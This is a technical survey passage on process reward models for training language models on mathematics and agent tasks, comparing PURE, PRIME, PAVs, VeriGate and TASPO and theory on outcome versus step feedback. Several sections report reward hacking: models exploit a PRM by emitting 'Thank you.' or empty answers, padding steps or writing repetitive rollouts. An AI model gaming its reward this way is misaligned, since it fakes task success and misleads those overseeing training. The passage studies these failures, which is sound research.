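Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the labels directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four data sets, then tested how well the PRMs chose among eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and how well they found errors on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench F1 score combines a PRM's accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions, and is low if either accuracy is low.

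| Step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions. The model trained on the judge's labels found errors better than the one trained on rollout labels, and the model trained on human labels did better still with less than a third of the data.

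The ranking depends on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts had the highest F1, 74.0, ahead of 68.2 with human labels and 60.9 with the judge. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8, compared with 44.3 with human labels and 36.1 with the judge. It also accepted only 41% of the fully sound solutions on OlympiadBench, which is also hard, while the judge-trained PRM accepted 97%. This would be expected if sound steps on hard problems often get a label of 0 because every continuation fails. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data had the opposite fault, accepting 94% of those sound solutions but locating only 7% of the errors.

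In best-of-8 selection, none of the four PRMs beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%, and training on human labels gave worse results than training on Qwen's rollouts. Best-of-8 accuracy counts only final answers, so a PRM gains nothing by rejecting a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty steps. A step reward could correct an outcome reward in these cases, and ProcessBench includes them. A released PRM that used *Math-Shepherd*'s method found the error in 14% of them, and the PRM trained on human labels found it in 38%.

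Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the first error. This left about 40% of the data and worked about as well as using the judge's labels for all of it. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they built with this filter reached an F1 of 73.5 and found the error in 54% of the lucky solutions. Two PRMs with implicit rewards reached an F1 of only about 31, which is unsurprising if such rewards track value.

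### When extra steps pay

A PRM that judges steps well can still be a bad training reward if the algorithm adds up its scores. Suppose the PRM gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the model can open its solution to the mask problem with harmless remarks such as "We need to find the number of masks". The table uses invented scores to compare three rollouts under a plain sum and three alternatives.

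| Rollout | Step scores | Sum | Clipped | Differences | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound steps | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Three remarks, then two sound steps | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.95, 0.95 | 4.87 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Three remarks, then "3 + 2 = 5 masks a day" | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.05 | 3.02 | −0.85 | −0.45 | 0.05 |

With the plain sum, the padded wrong solution gets a higher reward than the short correct one. Adding a reward of 1 for the correct answer would raise the short solution's total only to 2.90, which is still lower. Subtracting the average step score doesn't fix this either, because easy remarks score above average and difficult steps score below it.

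Clipping subtracts a threshold, here 0.9, from each score and replaces positive results with zero. The PRM can then penalise bad steps but not reward good ones, so padding a response with extra steps gains no reward. Because each extra step can still lose reward, the model may learn to write too little.

If the reward is the difference between successive scores, each step earns the change in score since the previous step, starting here from 0.5. These changes telescope, so the total is the last score minus 0.5. This works if each score describes the whole chain so far, as a step value does. If the PRM scores each step in isolation, the model can raise its total by ending a wrong solution with a harmless remark that scores 0.99.

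### Taking the minimum over steps

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, call their version of the minimum PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning). They point out that people already use the lowest step score to choose among solutions, whereas training normally uses the sum. In PURE, the worst step and every step before it get the lowest score as their return, and later steps get zero. To approximate this without rewriting the training code, they replace each step score $r_i$ by

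$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and sum as usual. A small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At their setting of 0.1, padding the correct mask solution would raise its total only from 0.95 to 0.97.

One training rollout from the PURE paper shows how its method differs from summing step scores. The model wrote three planning steps and six solution steps, some of them wrong. With summed scores, the planning steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps had negative advantages. Training on this rollout would teach the model to write planning steps and avoid solution steps. With PURE, all nine advantages were negative, and the lowest was at the first wrong step.

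The training runs confirmed this. With a PRM trained on PRM800K, both runs that used summed scores collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 Qwen2.5-Math-7B had fallen from 39.5% to about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks. Training with the minimum score stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

Using the minimum did not stop models from gaming the PRM. In every run that relied on the PRM alone, the model eventually learned to skip the solution and write something like "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at step 270, when PRM scores rose and accuracy fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues blame the PRM's architecture. It reads from left to right, so its score for a polite sentence cannot reflect the fact that no solution follows. The minimum may also contribute, since an extra step can lower it but never raise it. In another variant,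 the choice of baseline penalised solutions with many steps, and the model responded by writing a single very long step.

Adding an answer check for 10% of the problems prevented these failures in the main experiments. But when process rewards were doubled, a run on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed within five updates after the model began producing long, repetitive rollouts that still ended in the correct answer. The answer check rewarded these rollouts, and the PRM, whose training data contained none like them, did not penalize the repetition.

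### Progress measured with another model

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes *process advantage verifiers* (PAVs), which reward steps for progress rather than correctness. The purpose of the reward is to help the model find correct answers, and the model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way.

They define progress as the change in success probability when a second model, the *prover*, takes over after the step instead of before it. The weight on a step is

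$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu},$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the step's value under the model in training, $A^\mu$ is its progress under the prover $\mu$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Sampling from the prover at every step would be expensive, so a PAV learns to predict $A^\mu$.

The prover has to differ from the model in training, because progress measured with the model itself only repeats the gradient of the outcome reward. It also can't be too strong or too weak, since a prover that always succeeds or always fails gives good and bad steps the same progress. Setlur and colleagues found that the model itself can be a useful prover if it is given several attempts. Suppose a step raises the success probability of a single attempt from 0.05 to 0.20, which is progress of 0.15. With four attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 0.19 to 0.59, so progress is 0.40. With 64 attempts, it rises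 from 0.96 to almost 1, and progress is only 0.04.

A prover can be weaker than the model it helps, as long as the two broadly agree on which steps are good. If they don't, the additional term rewards steps that help only the prover. Something like this may have happened in the star-graph experiment described earlier, where the model learned nothing from rewards based on a stronger model.

### DeepSeek's objections and PRIME

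DeepSeek's report on R1 lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Labels made by a model may be too unreliable, and human labeling does not scale. A learned PRM is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it in response takes more computing time and complicates the training process.

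*Math-Shepherd*'s results illustrate the need to retrain the PRM as the model improves. On 500 MATH problems, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions from the original Mistral-7B gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After the model was trained with the same PRM as its reward, the PRM's choices were 41.1% accurate and the majority vote 42.3%. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that the PRM was no longer good enough to judge the improved model.

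Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) replied most directly in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. Their method, PRIME, applies the log-ratio rewards described above to single tokens, so nobody has to define a step. The PRM trains only on final-answer labels, which the training run produces anyway, so it can learn from the same rollouts as the model and change along with it. It starts as a copy of the model, which removes the separate stage of training a reward model. Each token's advantage combines the sum of the token rewards from that point on with the usual RLOO advantage from the answer check, both measured against the other rollouts.

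Updating the PRM was essential. Runs that started from a PRM already trained on additional rollouts did worse than runs that started from the plain copy. PRIME thus addresses DeepSeek's practical objections fairly well, but not the objection about correctness, because rewards learned from final answers can still favour a faulty step that leads to the right answer.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the early collapse to summing step rewards, but their own results support DeepSeek's view that a model trained with a fixed PRM alone eventually learns to exploit it.

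### Faster learning or higher accuracy

The table compares training with step rewards against training on final answers. Each row uses its own benchmarks, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model | Final-answer training | With step rewards | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | Mistral-7B | 31.3% on MATH | 33.0% | not reported |
| PAV | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | baseline | over 6% higher | 5 to 6 times fewer samples |
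| PRIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after fine-tuning | 36.9% on seven benchmarks | 41.0% | 2.5 times fewer samples |
| PURE, PRM only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% on five benchmarks | 49.3% | about 3 times fewer steps |
| PURE, PRM and some answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% on five benchmarks | 53.3% | about 3 times fewer steps |

*Math-Shepherd* compared PPO using a PRM with PPO using a learned ORM, and the PRM scored 1.7 points higher on MATH and 2.3 points higher on GSM8K. The baseline did not check answers against known ones, so these gains show that the PRM was a better learned reward than the ORM, but not that it was better than an answer check.

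PRIME's comparison does use an answer check, with 256 problems per step and four rollouts per problem. The 4.1-point lead is at step 240. PRIME averaged 36.8% at step 80, 36.5% at step 160 and 41.0% at step 240, so its 4.5-point rise between the last two checkpoints was larger than its lead over the baseline. It reached 43.9% at step 592, but longer training might have helped the baseline too. Cheng and colleagues tested the finished PRIME model on five mathematics benchmarks, where it averaged 48.9%. Their own model, trained from the same base on final answers alone, averaged 48.3%. The two models had different training data, but their similar scores suggest that PRIME mainly speeds up training.

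The 5.0-point gain in the last row of the table is weaker evidence for higher final accuracy than it appears, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain is 0.6 points. The same mixture gained 3.8 points over final-answer training on Qwen2.5-7B, spread over four of the five benchmarks, and 2.7 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which hides the later decline of the PRM-only runs. Still, the mixture used answers to only about 800 of the 8,000 problems, so a PRM can evidently make up for a shortage of answers.

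The speed-ups are measured in training steps or samples, not total computing time. PURE trains a 7-billion-parameter PRM on human labels, then runs it over 512 rollouts at each training step. PAVs need many partial rollouts from the prover before reinforcement learning begins. PRIME runs two extra copies of the model and trains one of them. In these results, step rewards fairly consistently speed up learning per sample, but the evidence that they raise final accuracy is much weaker.

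### VeriGate: a PRM for groups that all fail

Two designs from 2026 rely primarily on the answer check. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and makes no update when every rollout is right. It uses the PRM only when every rollout is wrong and GRPO has no gradient. The PRM therefore supplies a signal where the final answer gives none, rather than redistributing credit from the final answer. Groups with no right answers are common. Before training, the two Qwen2.5 models used in the paper failed every attempt on 42% to 46% of MATH problems and about 80% of the harder DAPO-Math problems.

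In these groups, each step gets the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps, normalised within the group. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| PRM score for the whole solution, no answer check | 10.0% |
| PRM score for the whole solution, only when all rollouts fail | 26.7% |
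| VeriGate's step scores, no answer check | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The paper reports a 20% improvement over GRPO for this model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average relative gains, so a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME (one more problem out of 30) counts as about 50%. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Restricting the PRM to failed groups matters most, since it makes even the crude whole-solution score useful. Crediting steps separately adds about one point.

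The runs without an answer check are also clear evidence of gaming. When the whole-solution score was the only reward, PRM scores rose quickly while accuracy barely changed. On a set of hard problems, the resulting model's solutions averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in its training but only 0.03 from an independent PRM. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two PRMs. Both models solved under 2% of these problems, so VeriGate's solutions scored higher on the independent PRM without being correct more often.

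Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages do not change if all the summed scores for a problem shift or rescale together. This result does not cover padding a rollout with extra steps. If two wrong rollouts have two and five steps, and every step scores 0.9, the summed scores average 2.3. Both steps of the short rollout fall below that average, while the first three steps of the long one rise above it. The longer rollout is favored without being any better, although the answer check limits the damage by taking over as soon as one rollout succeeds.

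### TASPO: sharing out the outcome's credit

TASPO, from Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, does redistribute credit. It applies to agents, models that carry out a task over many turns, and treats each turn as a step. The advantage $A$ of the whole attempt still comes from GRPO, and turn $t$ receives

$$\tilde A_t = w_t A, \qquad 1-\epsilon \le w_t \le 1+\epsilon, \qquad \text{average of } w_t = 1,$$

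with $\epsilon$ below 1. Suppose $A = 0.8$ and three turns have weights of 1.3, 1 and 0.7. They receive 1.04, 0.80 and 0.56, which still average 0.8. In a failed attempt with $A = -0.8$, the weights run the other way, so the best-supported action receives −0.56 and the worst −1.04. Harmless extra turns cannot raise the average, and no step score can turn a failure into a success.

The weights come from other attempts at the same task. A separate language model extracts advice from the successful attempts and keeps only the advice that fits the attempt in question. The model in training then computes how much more likely each of its actions would have been if it had seen this advice. Actions that become more likely than average count as better supported. The method limits the influence of any single token by clipping its change in log-probability.

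Across three benchmarks and three models, TASPO beat GRPO by 10.6 points on average, with the same number of attempts and updates. The gain was 11 to 27 points on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, but only 1 to 7 points on question answering with a search engine. These are not mathematics problems. The comparison with GRPO also leaves out the compute used by the model that writes the advice. The paper does not report its values for $\epsilon$ or for the setting that controls how strongly the weights respond.

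An experiment on ALFWorld compared ways to combine the outcome and step signals. GRPO alone succeeded 75.0% of the time. Training the model only to imitate its own advice-informed probabilities gave 28.1%, and adding that imitation to GRPO as a separate objective gave 81.7%. TASPO, which uses the step signal to divide the outcome's credit, reached 87.9%, so the step signal was more useful in that role than as an objective of its own.

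TASPO and VeriGate work in opposite circumstances. When no attempt in the group succeeds, TASPO has nothing to draw advice from and falls back on GRPO, which then has no gradient. Yang and colleagues note that preserving the average advantage does not preserve the direction of the gradient. The weights, unlike exact step credits, can therefore change what the model learns as well as how noisily it learns.

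### Process rewards at the end of 2026

In published work up to late 2026, step rewards supplement final-answer training but are not an established replacement for it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's mathematical reasoning by checking answers, and for proofs it later used a verifier's grade of the whole proof as the reward. The Qwen team published strong PRMs, but in its study it tested them on choosing solutions and finding errors, not as training rewards. In 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that the leading models relied mainly on verifiable outcomes and had not yet shown meaningful progress with denser rewards. These reports are from 2025 and cover few developers, so they are weak evidence about how the leading models of late 2026 were trained.

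Research has been moving towards agents. Of the 56 core credit assignment methods in Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, 31 deal wholly or partly with single agents, 21 with reasoning and four with groups of agents. Agents' attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one early mistake can spoil dozens of good actions. The case for finer credit is therefore stronger for agents than for mathematics, but intermediate actions are often harder to check. Zhang treats scores from PRMs and judges as proxies for a step's effect on the outcome unless they have been calibrated against actual continuations or interventions.

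It is also still unclear how to predict whether a PRM will make a good reward. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues for judging PRMs by their effect on the model they train, and the results above support this. Implicit PRMs were among the worst at locating errors in the Qwen team's tests, yet implicit rewards sped up training in PRIME. In *Stop Summation*, the same PRM ruined Qwen2.5-Math-7B within 25 steps when the algorithm summed its scores, but improved the model by ten points when the algorithm took the minimum.

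## Whether final answers carry enough information in principle

In the experiments described so far, step rewards usually sped up learning but rarely showed a clear gain in final accuracy. One possible reason is that final answers already contain most of the information a learner needs, and current training methods are slow to extract it. Several theoretical papers analyze how much data a learner would need with each kind of feedback if it used the data as well as possible. Their results range from final-answer feedback needing about as much data as step feedback to needing exponentially more, mostly because the papers make different assumptions about what the learner can see.

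### Step rewards, total rewards and coverage

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two kinds of data from past attempts of $H$ steps each. *Process data* include the steps and the reward for each one, while *outcome data* include the same steps but only the total reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

For example, a learner might walk through a corridor of 20 rooms. Each room has a left door and a right door that both lead to the next room, and each door gives a fixed reward that the learner doesn't know in advance. A process record lists all 20 rewards the learner receives, while an outcome record gives only their sum.

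The learner wants to know how well a new policy $\pi$ would do, but the data come from an old policy. A *coverage coefficient* measures how much more often the new policy does something than the old one did. It can compare single actions or whole trajectories:

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{P_h^{\text{new}}(s,a)}{P_h^{\text{old}}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{P^{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P^{\text{old}}(\tau)}.$$

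Here $P_h(s,a)$ is the probability that a policy reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$, and $P(\tau)$ is the probability that it follows the trajectory $\tau$. Suppose the old policy picks doors at random and the new one always goes left. The new policy uses each left door twice as often, so the state-action coverage is 2. But the old policy takes the all-left route once in $2^{20}$ attempts, so the trajectory coverage is about a million. It doubles with every extra room.

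With process data the smaller coefficient is enough, because the learner can estimate each door's payment separately. Jia and colleagues prove that it is also enough with outcome data, which give only the total for each route.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Their method is least-squares regression. From a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals:

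$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i\Big)^2.$$

Suppose a corridor has two rooms, and a route's total reward is the sum of the rewards for the doors chosen in each. Left-left earns 0.7, right-left 0.4 and left-right 0.5. Going right instead of left lowers the total by 0.3 in the first room and 0.2 in the second, so right-right must earn 0.2, even if nobody has ever taken that route. The totals don't determine the individual rewards, since adding 0.1 to the rewards for both doors in the first room and subtracting 0.1 from both in the second leaves every total the same. This ambiguity is harmless because every route passes through both rooms.

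Let $J(\pi)$ be the new policy's true expected total and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total according to the fitted rewards. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The learner can fit the rewards on half of the data, fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and run any method designed for process data. Even with process data, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can take on the order of $C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. Outcome data therefore cost at most a polynomial factor in $H$ more.

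### Why hidden errors do little harm

The regression makes only the total error along a route small, and only on routes the old policy takes. A large positive error at one step could cancel a large negative error at another, and a new policy might take a route that includes only one of them.

The proof rules this out using the *Markov property*, which means that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the attempt got there. Given a state that the old policy visits often, the errors before and after it vary independently, so their variances add. The total error is nearly always close to zero, so both variances must be small. Nearly every route to the state has therefore accumulated about the same error, say $c$, and nearly every continuation adds about $-c$.

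The error of a step from one such state to the next is then approximately the difference between their values of $c$. These differences telescope along a route through such states, so the total error is small even if the route is not in the data. At the remaining states, the errors vary a lot. The old policy must visit these states rarely, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often. The argument compares the policies one state at a time, which avoids multiplying their probability ratios along a whole route.

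### Advantages and Q-functions as step rewards

The second result in the paper concerns step rewards estimated by letting some policy $\mu$ finish the attempt, as the provers described earlier do. If the reward for each step is its exact advantage under $\mu$, the expected total for any policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so these rewards have the same best policy as the original rewards for any $\mu$. If the advantages are estimated, the loss is at most $2H\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square error of the estimates, plus any loss from imperfect optimisation, where $C$ is the coverage of the data used to estimate them.

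For text, the theorem follows from the telescoping sum shown earlier, in which the advantages along a chain add up to the outcome reward minus $\mu$'s starting success probability. But the theorem applies only if the algorithm credits each step with the advantages of all later steps as well as its own. Setlur and colleagues' process advantage verifiers add only the prover's advantage for the step itself, so the theorem does not guarantee that adding it preserves the best policy.

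A *Q-function* gives the expected reward after taking an action and then following a policy $\mu$. Using it as a step reward can change which policy is best. Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-step example, restated here as a choice of method. The model first picks method B or C, then finishes carefully or quickly. B succeeds with probability 1 if the model is careful and 0 if it is quick. C succeeds with probability 2/3 if the model is careful and 1/2 if it is quick. In this example, $\mu$ picks B and would finish quickly after either method.

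| Choices | True success probability | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, quick | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, quick | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

With Q-values as rewards, the model learns to pick C and loses a third of its success probability. Method C's first step earns 1/2 for the success $\mu$ would go on to achieve, and its second step is then rewarded for the same success. Using advantages as rewards avoids this double counting. The error comes from adding Q-values across steps, since weighting each step by the current model's own Q-value, without adding the later ones, gives the ordinary policy gradient.

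### Applying the theorem to language models

In the theorem, step rewards always add up to the outcome reward. An answer check fits this trivially because every step except the last gets a reward of 0. Human labels don't fit, since the garbled mask chain has an outcome reward of 1 but contains a false step, and no amount of outcome data would reveal that the step deserves a penalty. The theorem therefore compares two ways of recording the same objective, whereas Lightman and colleagues' raters added information that the final answers lacked.

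Coverage is a bigger problem. For a language model that picks one token at a time, the state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole trajectory and the two coefficients are essentially the same. Jia and colleagues point this out when they discuss preference training. If a new model makes each of 1,000 tokens in some chain 1% more likely than the old one did, the coverage coefficient is at least about 21,000. The guarantee for process data depends on the same coefficient, so the two kinds of feedback remain comparable in theory, but both guarantees become nearly useless.

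Coverage would be much smaller if all texts that establish "6 masks a day" counted as one state. This works only if the chance of success depends on what the text has established, not on its wording, and if the learner can recognise the same content in different words. Training on fresh rollouts also keeps coverage small, because the model that generates the data is nearly the same as the one being updated.

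The other terms are also large. A 7-billion-parameter reward model with 16 bits per parameter has $\log|\mathcal{R}| \approx 8 \times 10^{10}$, although counting possible models greatly exaggerates how much data a neural network needs. For a fixed error, the bound on the number of attempts grows with $H^3$, which is 1,000 for ten steps and about $10^{13}$ for 23,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that learning from outcome data requires this much more data. When Jia and colleagues adapted an existing process-data algorithm, their guarantee for outcome data was worse by a factor of $H^3$, and they leave open how much of the gap is real. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller polynomial gap, in which step rewards reduce the number of training episodes by a factor of order $n/\ln n$ for problems of size $n$, and reports an observed reduction of 4.8-fold.

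The amount of data a learner needs is different from the noise in a particular gradient estimate. If the earlier chain has 1,000 two-way choices and only one affects the answer, uniform credit takes 999 rollouts to bring the gradient's variance down to the squared length of the true gradient. A learner could instead be told that exactly one choice matters, and which option at each choice would be right if that choice mattered, but not which choice it is. Each rollout then rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so 17 rollouts identify the choice with more than 99% probability. The outcomes are the same in both cases, but the policy gradient does not use the information that only one choice matters.

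When a program checks the answers, nothing in the training problem is statistically unknown, because the reward function is available and adding a token to a text has a predictable result. The difficulty is computational. The sum over chains is too large to evaluate, so it has to be sampled. A theorem about sample size therefore can't show that GRPO or PPO will learn efficiently from outcomes.

### Learning while exploring

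The theorem also assumes a fixed data set, whereas a model in reinforcement learning generates its own attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to this case. Its algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, multiplied by the complexity of the function classes. $C_{\text{cov}}$, the *coverability*, is the coverage that the best possible data distribution would achieve over all the policies under consideration. The number of attempts is within about a factor of $H$ of what a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

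The algorithm fits the reward function and the value function together. Fitting the rewards first and then using them to guide exploration can fail completely, because exploration based on a wrong reward model may never collect the data needed to correct that model. Since adding text is deterministic, a simpler version that fits only a value function could in principle apply to language models. However, coverability is again enormous if every distinct text counts as a separate state.

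Without bounded coverability, outcome feedback can require exponentially more attempts than step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct a family of problems with only two steps and rewards that depend on $d$ features. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough. With only the total reward, any algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially in $d$ to get within 0.1 of the best policy. Credit assignment can therefore be hard even in a short chain, because the sum of two rewards can be very hard to learn even when each is simple to learn separately.

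### The critical horizon

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about long chains. Emadi models a chain as a sequence of abstract states, such as "on track" and "minor error", in which the next state depends only on the current one. He asks how many final outcomes a learner needs to tell whether step $t$ was sound or faulty, if the same rules govern all later steps in both cases.

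The *$\chi^2$-divergence* measures how easy two distributions are to tell apart, and distinguishing them takes roughly one over the divergence in samples. Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence just after step $t$. The central assumption is that every later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta < 1$ of it, because sound and faulty chains can move into the same states. At the end of the chain at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is left, so keeping the sum of the two error probabilities below $\epsilon$ takes at least

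$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes when $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2 \le 1$. Solving for the distance gives the *critical horizon*, beyond which $n$ outcomes are not enough:

$$H - t \le \frac{\ln\!\big(n\Delta^2/(1-\epsilon)^2\big)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the horizon is about 110 steps for $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 for $\eta = 0.7$. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps for $\eta = 0.9$ and fewer than two for $\eta = 0.7$.

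A two-state example shows how the signal fades with distance. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of moving the chain from on track to off track or back again, which makes $\eta = 0.81$, and the answer is correct if the chain ends on track. If one candidate step always leaves the chain on track and another does so half the time, their success probabilities ten steps later are 67% and 50%, and about ten outcomes are enough to begin telling them apart. After 50 steps the probabilities are 50.3% and 50%, and telling them apart takes around 40,000 outcomes. After 100 steps it takes more than a billion.

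As a remedy, Emadi proposes intermediate checks, which shorten the distance the signal has to travel. If every step loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced checks are best. A 330-step chain with a critical horizon of 110 would need at least two checks.

Emadi also argues that repeated rollouts help little, because $W$ rollouts with correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to only $W/(1+(W-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. On GSM8K the measured correlation was about 0.49, so 16 rollouts were equivalent to about two independent ones. But this correlation probably reflects differences in difficulty between problems, which limit how well repeated rollouts estimate an average over problems. More continuations still give a better estimate of one step's value, because separately sampled continuations of the same text by the same model are independent.

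Experiments on artificial chains confirm the bound. With $\eta = 0.7$ and 1,000 samples per hypothesis, accuracy at identifying the step fell from 89% one step before the end to chance about 23 steps before the end, close to the predicted limit of 26. But Emadi did not measure $\eta$ for a language model's reasoning, so the critical horizon of real chains is unknown.

### Whether the two results conflict

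The critical-horizon bound concerns detecting a faulty step, while the theorem of Jia and colleagues concerns estimating how well a policy performs. If sound and faulty versions of a step lead to success rates of 50.3% and 50%, the fault is hard to detect from outcomes, but it also hardly affects the success rate. Missing the fault therefore does little harm when a model is trained only to get answers right, but it matters if the aim is sound reasoning, because one false step makes the whole chain unsound. Emadi notes that a 100-step chain whose steps are each sound with 99% probability is entirely sound only 37% of the time.

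They also let the learner use different information. In Emadi's setup the learner observes the whole chain, but the bound counts only outcome labels. Suppose the learner in the two-state example can see which state the chain is in at each step, but doesn't know which state is good. It can learn which is good from the last step, where the state determines the outcome, and it can estimate the switching rates by watching the chains. By multiplying the effects backwards from the last step, it could estimate the effect of a step 100 steps earlier to within roughly 15% from about 1,000 rollouts, instead of the billion or more needed with outcomes alone.

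Emadi explains the disagreement differently, arguing that coverage grows exponentially in deep processes and so violates the theorem's assumption. Trajectory coverage does grow this way. But in the two-state example, if the chain is equally likely to start in either state, state-action coverage is at most 40 at every depth. The theorem's assumption therefore holds, yet the signal from an early step still vanishes.

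The argument about coverage is stronger when mistakes are fatal. If each of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time and no error can be repaired, only one rollout in about 38,000 is correct. Few chains in the data stay on track to the end, so state-action coverage grows exponentially with chain length. Feedback on each step would let the model improve the early steps long before it produced a correct answer. But if the model already solves the problem half the time, a fatal error early in the chain lowers the success probability from about one half to zero, and a handful of continuations can detect that drop at any depth. Step feedback therefore has its clearest theoretical advantage when correct answers are extremely rare, which is also when group baselines get no gradient.

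Existing measurements don't support one of Emadi's explanations, that value networks give nearly constant predictions because outcomes contain too little information about early steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value network made larger errors towards the end of a chain, whereas this explanation implies that errors should be largest at the beginning. They also estimated values fairly accurately using only the final answers of nine continuations per step, so the outcomes contained information that the network had failed to learn.

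### When judging answers teaches a model to check steps

A learner that reads the chain can apply what it learns about one step to similar steps elsewhere. Fan and colleagues relied on this in the experiment described earlier, where a judge trained only on final-answer labels also became better at finding wrong steps.

They also derive how much the judge's written assessment must reveal about the steps. Let $S$ be the judge's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything, $Z$ the assessment, $Y$ the true step labels, and $D$ whether the answer is right. If the judge's error rate is $e$, then

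$$I(Z; Y \mid S) \;\ge\; \mathcal{H}(D \mid S) - h(e) - \mathcal{H}(D \mid Y, S).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the assessment adds about the step labels. On the right, $\mathcal{H}$ is the remaining uncertainty about $D$, and $h(e)$ is the uncertainty of a coin that comes up heads with probability $e$. The result follows because a judge with few errors must have removed most of its initial uncertainty about the answer by writing the assessment, and information about the answer must also be information about the steps if the step labels nearly determine whether the answer is right.

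Suppose half the solutions are right, the judge can't predict which ones better than chance before writing its assessment, and the steps determine the answer. With a 10% error rate, the assessment must contain at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the step labels. If the judge could predict the answer with 90% accuracy before writing, the bound would be zero.

The bound is at most one bit, because $D$ has only two values. An assessment that said only "there is a mistake somewhere" could satisfy it. Finding the first wrong step among ten, or establishing that there is none, can take up to 3.5 bits. The result explains why outcome training can encourage a judge to check steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will find the mistake.

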